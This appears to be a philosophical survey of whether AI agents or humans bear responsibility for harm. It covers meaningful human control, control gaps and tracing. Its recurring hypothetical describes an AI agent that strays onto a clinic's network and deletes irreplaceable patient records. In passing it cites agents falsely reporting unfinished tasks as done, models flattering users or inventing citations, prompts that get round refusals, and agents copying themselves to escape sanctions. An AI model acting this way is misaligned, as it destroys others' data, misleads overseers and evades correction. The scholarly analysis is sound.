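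A machine might correct every one of its errors and still not understand why they mattered, so Cogley's reply that it can correct them without pain doesn't help much here. A more promising reply is that people understand many harms they have never experienced. Someone who has never been seriously ill can see why a clinic needs its records. Véliz could answer that this person has at least been frightened or hurt in other ways, and can reason from those experiences. This suggests that the underlying disagreement is about whether acting for a moral reason requires caring about it, or only recognising it and being guided by it. List's conditions, as he states them, require only the latter. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a perfect moral zombie would pass them all.

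### Optimisation

Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* bases its argument on a system's design, not on feelings. Sarma argues that a system governed by norms must treat some actions as forbidden, rather than as drawbacks to be weighed against benefits (incommensurability). It must also be able to stop when it is about to take a forbidden action, even if continuing has the highest expected value (apophatic responsiveness). The decision to stop can't come from more calculation, because a system whose calculations have gone wrong can't rely on them to detect the problem. If a second process checked the first, a third would have to check the second, and so on. Sarma instead models the decision on how we pull a hand away from a hot stove without working out that we should.

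Sarma thinks language models fail on both counts because of how developers train them. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. That score has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety. In Sarma's example, if accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. A model refuses a harmful request only because refusing scores highest, not because it recognises a prohibition. A clever prompt can therefore get round the refusal by making compliance score higher. If this is right, the agent in the server case could give deleting other people's data a very low score, but could never treat it as off limits.

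The weakest part of this argument is the step from how developers train a model to how it works afterwards. Training raises a model's score, but when a finished language model acts, it normally calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, not that score. To the objection that evolution optimised human beings too, Sarma replies that evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own logic instead of constantly calculating what is good for reproduction. But something similar seems to be true of a trained network. If evolution could produce a brain that treats some actions as forbidden, we need a further reason to think that training could never produce a network that does.

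Sarma also counts the selection of each output as a kind of maximisation. A model that always picks the most probable word does maximise something, but so does almost any behaviour if we choose the right quantity. Sarma makes much the same point against theories that explain all human behaviour as optimisation.

Sarma says observation can establish that a system lacks the capacity for norms, but can never prove that a system has it. Sarma cites flattery and invented legal citations as signs that language models lack this capacity. People also flatter and bluff, but Sarma says they have the capacity and are failing to use it. Without an independent way to tell an unused capacity from a missing one, the same failures can't show that people have it and machines don't.

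Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only systems that optimisation determines completely. Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build a different kind of machine that met both conditions. The argument is therefore against holding today's language models responsible, not against machine responsibility in general.

### Goals that somebody else chose

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot could have all the capacities of a moral agent and still not be responsible. They draw on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on how an agent acquired its values. A robot's values come from its designers, and Hakli and Mäkelä think this history deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. Guidance control likewise requires the mechanism behind an act to be the agent's own, and Sparrow's full autonomy requires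 ends that the agent has in some sense chosen.

An obvious reply is that people don't choose their first values either, since children get them from their parents and their own nature. People can later examine these values and give some of them up, which is perhaps the difference, but a machine might be able to do this too. Companies also start with purposes that their founders gave them, and List doesn't think this prevents them from being responsible.

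Defenders of the objection must explain why being designed undermines responsibility more than being brought up does. Cases in which someone secretly implants new values in an adult suggest that history matters, but it is much less clear that training a machine is more like those cases than like raising a child. The answer may vary between machines, perhaps depending on whether the training left the machine able to question what it had learned.

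In the server case, the firm chose the goal of keeping the disks from filling up, but the agent found its own way to the clinic. An employee's goals often come from her employer too, yet we hold her responsible for how she pursues them, partly because she can object to an instruction or resign. If the agent can only look for better ways to free up disk space, and can't ask whether it should, its position is quite different from hers. An agent that could refuse the task on moral grounds would be a better candidate for responsibility, even though the firm had still chosen the task.

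### Tests of moral competence in language models

Experiments can partly answer whether current models recognise and weigh moral reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, six language models and members of the public answered questions about twelve short moral stories from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information might matter. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of these, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. GPT-4o's score for identifying the important features implies that it would win about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

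The writer of a story like these has already chosen which facts to include, so much of the reader's task is already done. The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories with the morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies it would lose about 59% of comparisons, and it was also worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the human group in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

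These results bear on List's moral agency condition, which requires the ability to make moral judgements, and on his knowledge condition. The agent in the server case needed to notice that what looked like stale copies were a clinic's only patient records, and several models had trouble with this kind of task. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison favoured the humans in one respect, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the other human group in the second experiment. Either their training doesn't help with such stories, or judges from the general public don't notice the benefit.

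Answering questions about a story is also different from acting in one. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models as agents in simulated workplaces, with a single decision to make in each scenario. Most of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were newer than the ones Kilov and colleagues tested. In one scenario, a chemical leak is getting worse and an engineer wants the agent to intervene, but the agent has been told to wait for legal review. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the last, someone asks a financial firm's agent about its data policies, and the agent can answer directly or just link to the policy. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

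These runs tested whether a model's decisions followed any consistent policy, and neither choice counted as correct. Changing only the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. In the data policy scenario, six models often chose each action about half the time. Raising the stakes had a more orderly effect. Most models either kept to the same choice or moved steadily in one direction, and only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs showed substantial reversals.

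This evidence bears on whether a model responds to reasons, which both guidance control and List's moral agency condition require. Higher stakes often give an agent a new moral reason, but new wording doesn't, so the models seem to respond both to moral reasons and to a good deal that has nothing to do with morality. Libert and colleagues conclude that none of the nine models has a coherent policy across the three scenarios. They tested no humans, though, and people's moral judgements also vary with wording. A swing of 99 points would worry us in an employee, but we don't usually require people to be perfectly consistent before we hold them responsible.

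Consistency isn't enough for responsibility either, because a simple rule could produce it. Llama 3.3 got a perfect score in the chemical leak scenario, and the researchers report that several smaller models did well there by always deferring to the engineer, however high the stakes.

Libert and colleagues also ran versions in which everyone involved agreed on what the agent should do, which are relevant to Cogley's requirement that a machine respond to criticism. In the data policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave the details itself even though the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 always did what everyone wanted in that scenario, although its choices had been unstable when the right answer was unclear.

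None of these experiments can distinguish a model that understands a moral reason from one that reproduces what people who understand it would say or do. Haas and colleagues, whose work Libert and colleagues discuss, call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that requires concern for others and the capacity for responsibility. But because this definition already includes the capacity for responsibility, it can't help us find out whether a machine could be responsible.

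### Legal personhood for an agent without an owner

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind set these conditions aside in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They propose that the law treat such an agent as a person so that it can be sanctioned.

Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on the law of shipping. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so the law allows claimants to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear in court, the court can have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. For agents that do have owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest reviving the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside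 for a slave's business dealings and that capped what the owner could owe. An AI agent might likewise have to carry registered capital or insurance.

This proposal assigns responsibility to the machine without claiming that the machine already had it. It concerns only liability, so nobody needs to believe that the ship did anything wrong. Leibo and colleagues would not accept the distinction between assigning responsibility and discovering it, because they think personhood is always a status that a community confers, even on human beings. But the distinction still matters in practice. A court can create a debt by ruling that an agent must pay, but it can't make the agent understand what it did to the clinic by ruling that it understood.

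The loss of human control does matter here, because the proposal is mainly for cases in which no responsible human can be found. But the agent becomes a legal person because no such human can be found, not because it has become more capable.

List proposes that regulators step in earlier and allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI's quality. Leibo and colleagues don't require moral abilities, but they do need agents to have something to lose and no easy way to escape sanctions. They admit that escape is a problem, because an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest company closes and reopens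 under another name to get rid of its debts. In the out-of-reach version of the server case, a court could declare that the agent owes the clinic money and then find nothing to seize.

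## Meaningful human control: what it requires and what its loss means

The agent in the server case gains no new moral abilities when the firm removes the approval screen, but the removal might change what the firm is responsible for. Whether it does depends on what kind of control the firm needed in the first place. Philosophers usually discuss this as "meaningful human control", the degree and kind of control that people need in order to be responsible for what an autonomous system does.

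The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which grew quickly from 2013. The campaign group Article 36 demanded that humans, not computers, keep control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, although nobody had worked out in detail what the phrase meant. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as no firm commitment.

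The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only nominal. A soldier who must press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but has no information for judging any of them.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's account of the control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible even if everything they do has a complete causal explanation. In their view, responsibility depends on the "mechanism" behind an action, the process that led the person to act, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

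This mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that it recognises the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leads the person to act on them in at least some. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but be unable to do so. The test is how the same mechanism would respond if the circumstances, and the reasons they provided, were different, not whether the person could have changed his circumstances.

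The mechanism must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by believing, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects. This excludes brainwashing, which can leave someone responding sensibly to reasons through a process that somebody else put there. A decision left to chance can still meet the condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, so she can't blame it for the result.

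An AI agent that nobody can predict is in some ways like the coin. A person can have full guidance control over her decision to rely on something unpredictable, which counts against Matthias's view that unpredictability deprives people of the control that responsibility requires.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they adapt both requirements of guidance control to such mechanisms.

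Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition: the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the facts as a thermometer follows the temperature. Imagine a weapon with a sensor that detects children near a target. The sensor tracks their presence if two things are true:

- If children were there, it would report them.
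- If no children were there, it would not report any.

The weapon's behaviour must depend on human reasons, so that if the commander's reasons for attacking had been different, the weapon would have behaved differently. No system does this every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable the weapon must be for a given purpose.

A system can get the right results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

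The agent in the server case may have made a similar mistake. Suppose it recognises stale copies by their age. That works on the firm's own machines, where old files usually have newer versions, but not at the clinic, where the old files are the only copies. The firm wanted to delete only files that nobody needed. The agent deleted records the clinic needed, so it wasn't tracking the firm's reason, even if every earlier deletion had been correct.

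Tracking also depends on what the people around a system know. A fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much is good enough for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. A firm could therefore lose control of an agent when an experienced engineer leaves, even if the agent doesn't change.

The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one human who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

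The name "tracing condition" is confusing because philosophers also speak of tracing a drunk driver's crash back to his earlier choice to drink. Tracing in that sense means finding a past decision that makes someone responsible. The tracing condition instead requires that there be a suitable person, whether or not anyone has made a bad decision.

Neither condition requires the machine to understand morality. Even if Véliz is right that algorithms understand nothing about pain, people could still have meaningful control over them.

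### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for wanting a system to do something. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, like a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and usually more remote, like her plan to get home safely. A society's traffic laws are even more distal. People often have distal reasons without any proximal ones, as when a train passenger wants to arrive on time but has no view about how fast the train should take each bend.

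A self-driving car can brake whenever its owner presses the pedal and still fail to respond to her wish to travel safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's sensors missed a lorry crossing the road and the driver didn't brake. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it did respond to his proximal reasons. But it didn't respond to his intention to arrive safely, because it couldn't detect the lorry or recognise that he wasn't ready to take over. A better system might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings.

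This is why supervision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. In the supervised version of the server case, the engineer can cancel any deletion, so the agent responds to her proximal reasons. But a misleading label on her screen can leave her with no control over whether the agent destroys something valuable, even if she approves every deletion by hand. An unsupervised agent, by contrast, might reliably stay on the firm's own network and never delete a file that has no backup. The firm would have more meaningful control over that agent than over the supervised one.

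People can also gain control by changing a system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, the firm could have disconnected its network from the clinic's.

So anyone who claims that humans stop being responsible for harm caused by AI has to show that they lost the kind of control that responsibility requires. It isn't enough to show that no human was watching or approving what the AI did.

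### When one or both conditions fail

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They count both conditions for meaningful human control as met, since the weapon does what she wants and she understands it. She is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control helps make people responsible for what a system does, but they can still misuse the system.

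A system can fail to track human reasons even when somebody understands it. Suppose the engineer knows that the agent selects files for deletion by their age, and that people will hold her responsible for what it deletes, but she runs it on the connected network anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that don't track reasons to people acting under the influence of powerful drugs or phobias. These conditions often excuse people, but the comparison doesn't excuse the engineer, because she chose to act through a mechanism she knew was defective, while the agoraphobic man didn't choose his phobia. She is more like someone who takes a drug knowing how it will affect them. If she had tested the agent carefully and had good reason to think it wouldn't delete files that people needed, the deletion would look much more like an accident.

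Tracking can also succeed while tracing fails, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare to brainwashing. Suppose the firm inherits an agent from a company it has bought. The agent follows the firm's data policies well, but nobody left at the firm understands how it works or thinks of its actions as their own. The agent might cause no trouble for years. If it then does harm, perhaps because the policies were bad, nobody will have been in a position to foresee it. The managers may still be to blame for running a system that none of them understood.

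Tracing can also fail because the necessary understanding is divided between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it, but overestimate what it can do because they have too little training. No single person meets the whole condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see the same danger when a car manufacturer knows its system's limits and uses terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers who don't know them. In the server case, knowledge is divided between the developer and the firm in much the same way.

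This excuses both groups too easily. The programmers could have warned the commanders, and the commanders could have asked for better training. The condition also depends partly on whether people see the system's behaviour as their own responsibility. It makes sense to design for this, because people who feel responsible are more likely to prevent harm. But if we used that feeling to decide whom to blame, a firm could escape blame by taking no interest in what its agent did.

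In the out-of-reach version, both conditions may fail. The agent misjudges which files people need, and its owner, the only person who understood it, may be dead. If both conditions fail, nobody has meaningful control over the agent when it deletes the records. If anyone is responsible, it must be for something they did earlier, such as releasing an agent that could keep running without them.

### Whose reasons should a system track?

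Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reason" can mean two things. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. That belief, together with her desire to stay dry, is her motivating reason. But if it isn't going to rain, nothing actually counts in favour of taking the umbrella, so she has no normative reason to. Writers on meaningful human control often describe systems as tracking people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

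Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking the drug, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If meaningful human control is modelled on the kind of control she lacks, a system must track normative reasons.

But this causes a problem if normative reasons are the same for everyone. A utilitarian thinks that harm to the clinic's patients gives everybody a reason to protect the records. An agent that protected the records would then be tracking the engineer's reasons, the developer's reasons and the reasons of a stranger in another country. We couldn't use the tracking condition to determine which of these people was responsible for what the agent did.

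Veluwenkamp sees three ways for defenders of meaningful human control to avoid this problem. They could deny that normative reasons are the same for everyone, but they would then have to reject many forms of consequentialism. They could go back to motivating reasons, but then they could no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could stop using the tracking condition to decide who is responsible and use only the tracing condition, which is the option he prefers.

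The case of the commander who orders the unlawful attack supports his preference. If a system must track good reasons, her weapon fails the tracking condition, because all the good reasons were against the attack. She is still responsible for the attack, because she understood the weapon and chose to use it. People can therefore remain responsible for a system that has stopped tracking good reasons.

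### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real problem is that machines can have control gaps.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a shortfall in an agent's causal control compared with the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it isn't a moral agent. An agent has such a gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes doesn't have one, however terrible the crash. The standard may be stricter for machines, because we may forgive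 human weaknesses but not similar ones in something we have designed.

They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists when blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So blame can't be both fitting and impossible.

This argument depends heavily on the definition of a responsibility gap. Someone who believes in such gaps can coherently say that a harm *seems* to call for a responsible agent, but that nobody meets the conditions for being one. Veluwenkamp has since proposed splitting the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, 2025).

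We can accept that people have a duty to close control gaps even if responsibility gaps are possible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assign this duty to a machine's "enablers", including its designers, manufacturers and regulators. One way to fulfil it is to turn the machine into a full moral agent, but they also describe less ambitious ways. In the server case, the developer could train the agent to recognise files that people still need, and give the engineer better information for intervening. The firm could remove the agent's ability to delete anything outside its own network. A regulator could ban such agents from networks connected to medical records.

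Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a control gap in a machine must be due to a failure by its enablers. Suppose the machine has a dangerous defect that no available test could have revealed. If a risk is unacceptable only when people could have known about it, the machine has no control gap. If the actual danger is enough, it has a gap, but the enablers may have done nothing wrong. Either way, a machine can be dangerously out of control without anyone being at fault.

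### Control exercised in advance

Baum and colleagues want the head of a research group to set rules for her busy agent. They see this as a way of controlling the agent before it acts, by setting and revising the reasons it acts on. The head writes a "normative agenda" setting out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. After the agent has worked for a while, she reads the records of what it did and revises the agenda.

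Her agent works as a secretary and declines many meetings for her. Each refusal makes sense because the time is already taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of requests for supervision. She would object to this pattern, because supervising students is part of her job, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal. She may not have realised she needed a rule about students until she saw the results. She can then add one and check the next week's records to see whether it worked.

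A human secretary might have known without being told that students matter. Baum and colleagues point out that people learn such things from their training and workplace, and that a manager can ask whether an employee understands why something is important. An AI agent may not have picked up this background, and a good answer from it doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently. The employer therefore has to spell out more of her distal reasons.

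Baum and colleagues also use the employer's role to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about shared reasons. Perhaps everyone has some reason to care about students, but the head of the group has a particular duty to her own students because she supervises them. An agent that responds to this duty is tracking *her* reasons. This is a good reply where somebody clearly occupies the relevant role, but it doesn't help when an agent has no owner or when several people share the role and we need to single one out. It also suggests that she is responsible more because of her role than because the agent tracks her reasons.

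The proposal does make it easier to find out what went wrong. If the firm in the server case never told its agent to leave other organisations' files alone, the firm wrote a bad agenda. If the agent's records showed it exploring the clinic's network for weeks and nobody at the firm read them, the firm failed to inspect. But if the firm wrote a clear rule and checked the records, and the agent broke the rule anyway, Baum and colleagues think the system's provider has to answer for the breach.

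It is much less certain whether current agents can follow such an agenda. Several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested had trouble noticing what mattered morally, and an agent can't apply a rule about irreplaceable records if it doesn't notice that the records are irreplaceable. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't, which could mislead anyone relying on their reports. They conclude that people should delay deploying a high-risk agent that can't meet the requirements of this kind of oversight.

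They also admit that a firm could write an agenda and hold regular inspections just to look responsible. The method is demanding even for people who take it seriously, because somebody has to keep reading the records. They developed it for one person overseeing one or more agents, so it doesn't yet cover deployments in which several people share oversight or many agents negotiate with each other.

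### Is losing control itself a failure?

Even if people need meaningful control to be responsible, they don't necessarily stop being responsible when they lose it. They can be responsible for losing control, as a drunk driver is.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before the flight, he has a duty to check, or have somebody check, that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system then won't let him avoid a crash, he may be responsible for the crash, even though he could do nothing in the air. If he did everything properly but a mechanic or designer did not, that person may be responsible instead. Responsibility in this example shifts from one human to another, not to the aircraft.

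A similar duty applies to the firm in the server case. Before it switched the agent on, the firm knew that no engineer could react fast enough to stop every bad deletion, and it could have limited what the agent could delete. The firm may therefore have failed in its duty before the agent reached the clinic, whether it gave control away or the agent escaped.

Sometimes, though, an agent gets out of control even though everybody did what they should. Blaming anyone for the loss of control is then hard to justify, but Baum and colleagues think the person the agent works for would still owe an explanation.

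Being responsible for losing control is different from being responsible for the harm that follows. Suppose two firms remove the same safeguards from copies of the same agent and, by chance, only one firm's agent causes a clinic to lose its records. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that people at both firms are directly to blame for the control gap, but that only those at the firm whose agent did the harm are also indirectly to blame for the lost records. Sparrow could agree that people at both firms are to blame for the control gap but deny that any of them are to blame for the lost records, just as he blames commanders for using child soldiers but not for what the children then do.

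## The view that humans remain answerable after control is lost

If Sparrow's principle covers the agent in the server case, the clinic can complain that the firm gave up control, but it can't hold anyone at the firm responsible for the lost records. His opponents have four grounds for holding people answerable for a harm they could no longer prevent: an earlier choice, the risk they imposed on others, a promise to accept responsibility, or a duty to answer for harm even without fault.

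### Tracing to an earlier choice

The standard example of tracing is the drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009), he couldn't control his car when he ran over a pedestrian, but he could control whether he got drunk, and everybody knows, or should know, that drinking impairs driving.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that a drunk driver is responsible for his lack of control in two ways, because he caused it by drinking and then drove anyway. Porter thinks the same is true of the people behind an autonomous system. In the server case, the firm caused its lack of control by removing the approval screen, and then left the agent running.

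Tracing works only if the person had both control and knowledge at the earlier time. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that the knowledge is often missing. One of his examples is Jeff, who notices at fifteen that the boys who do well with girls are mostly jerks, and trains himself to be like them. He succeeds so well that being a jerk becomes part of his character. As a middle-aged manager, he tells some long-time employees, rudely and without a thought, that they have lost their jobs. We hold him responsible for this. But if he can no longer help being rude, we have to trace his responsibility back to a decision he made at fifteen, when he couldn't have foreseen laying anybody off. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

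Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can overcome his character. But their main reply is that Jeff only needed to foresee the outcome in general terms to be responsible for it. At fifteen, he couldn't have foreseen that he would fire these people on this day, or perhaps that he would fire anyone, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

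If that is right, the firm only needs to have foreseen that the agent might delete something somebody needed, not that the clinic would be affected. The reply needs a limit, though, because almost any harm is foreseeable if described generally enough. Parents can foresee that their child will hurt somebody at some point, but this doesn't make them responsible for everything the child does. A plausible limit is that the harm must be of the kind that made the earlier choice risky. The approval screen was there to stop bad deletions, so the firm can't claim that a bad deletion was unforeseeable. If the agent had sent threatening emails to the clinic's patients instead, the firm would have a better excuse.

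A different objection uses the example of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens safely. He gives up control on purpose and for a good reason. In *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, Agule argues that if Odysseus's helplessness had led to some later wrong, Odysseus would have been unlucky but not blameworthy. Agule argues that we should reject tracing because it exposes people like Odysseus to blame.

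Many people who deploy AI are more like Odysseus than like Dan. Porter imagines a care home that uses lifting robots to help residents stand up and to spare staff heavy work. The makers developed the robots with physical therapists and specialists in ageing. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and together these make the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. The manager gave up control, but he did nothing comparable to drinking before driving.

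Porter asks two questions about such cases. The first is whether we can attribute the harm to the people who delegated the task, so that their conduct is open to moral appraisal. Porter thinks we can, and includes the developers and regulators who prepared and approved the system as well as whoever switched it on. The second is whether these people are to blame. They are if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system didn't justify the risk. The care home is probably not to blame by this test. The firm in the server case is harder to excuse if it removed the screen only to save an engineer's wages.

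Under Porter's principle, we can attribute the results of delegation to those who delegated, just as if they had acted personally. This would be too strong for most delegation between humans. If a manager asks an assistant to book a room and the assistant insults the receptionist, we don't judge the manager as though she had delivered the insult. Porter can reply that today's AI systems are much more tightly bound to their builders' purposes than an assistant is to a manager's. That reply is fair, but it gets weaker as the systems get more freedom.

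On Porter's account, the quality of the earlier decision determines who is to blame. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016) reports Matt King's more radical view that recklessness or negligence can fully explain why people like the drunk driver are responsible. If King is right, we can drop tracing and just ask what risks people were entitled to take.

### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer that question with the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, the cost of building it, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer from it. A bridge, for example, might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons for a hundred years, within a given range of temperatures.

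Suppose the bridge collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no reason to know that it was too lax, Simpson and Müller think the responsibility may be public. But nobody is to blame if the cause was a flood of a size expected once in 300 years, and building for such floods would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

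In Simpson and Müller's terms, a system fails *inside* its tolerance level when it fails in conditions where it ought to have worked, and somebody is to blame unless they have an excuse. A failure *outside* the tolerance level is one that nobody had a duty to prevent, so nobody is to blame for it, though somebody may still owe compensation. Their example is the malaria drug Mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. If it is acceptable for one patient in a thousand to have them, the seller can be justified in selling the drug, even knowing that it will harm some people and that they may have to be compensated.

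They reject Sparrow's excuse for commanders who use partly autonomous weapons. They argue that it is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let her drive off alone, even if she can nearly drive. For the same reason, they hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, responsible for killings those children carried out. They accept that nobody was fully responsible for the murder of James Bulger, a toddler whom two ten-year-olds killed in England in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But those parents, unlike Kony, had not armed anyone or sent anyone to kill.

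For weapons, Simpson and Müller set the tolerance level by requiring that the weapons pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They set these conditions partly in response to the complaint that robots protect one country's soldiers by shifting risk onto another country's civilians. To see when an unequal distribution of risk is unfair, they consider 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths.

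| Policy | What happens to the risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million, and 1 million people's rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | 10 million people's risk disappears, and the other 10 million people's falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Sacrificing the minority saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others. The unequal reduction makes nobody less safe. Simpson and Müller think weapons that met their conditions would resemble the unequal reduction, because both soldiers and civilians would be safer, though soldiers would gain more.

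In the server case, the firm's use of its agent looks more like the sacrifice of a minority. A human engineer who found herself in a clinic's storage would almost certainly have stopped, so the clinic previously faced hardly any risk from the firm. The agent exposes the clinic to a new risk, while the firm gets the benefit. If we apply Simpson and Müller's conditions to software, the agent has probably failed inside its tolerance level, and somebody at the firm, the developer or a regulator is to blame. But this depends on how often such agents go wrong compared with people. We can't judge that from one lost set of records, just as we can't judge whether a drug is acceptable from one patient's hallucinations.

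Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some harm. If the tolerance level allowed a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths. They suggest that this gap exists only for systems that can't choose their own ends, which would include every system that chooses only its means. They therefore concede part of the claim that humans stop being responsible, but for a reason that has little to do with lost control. The people involved are blameless because they did nothing wrong, as they would be if a bridge had failed within its tolerance level.

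### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to assign responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon does to its programmers or its commander, but they think a commander could fairly take on that responsibility voluntarily. Before the weapons were deployed, a general or president would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the machines do. Accepting this would be a condition of high office, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do. The person who signed would also get the credit if the machines did well. They argue that the weapons should not be deployed unless someone is willing to sign.

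Champagne and Tonkens compare this to scapegoating someone who has consented. The proposal has practical advantages. If the head of the firm had signed such a promise, the clinic would know whom to approach, and she would have had a strong reason to test the agent first.

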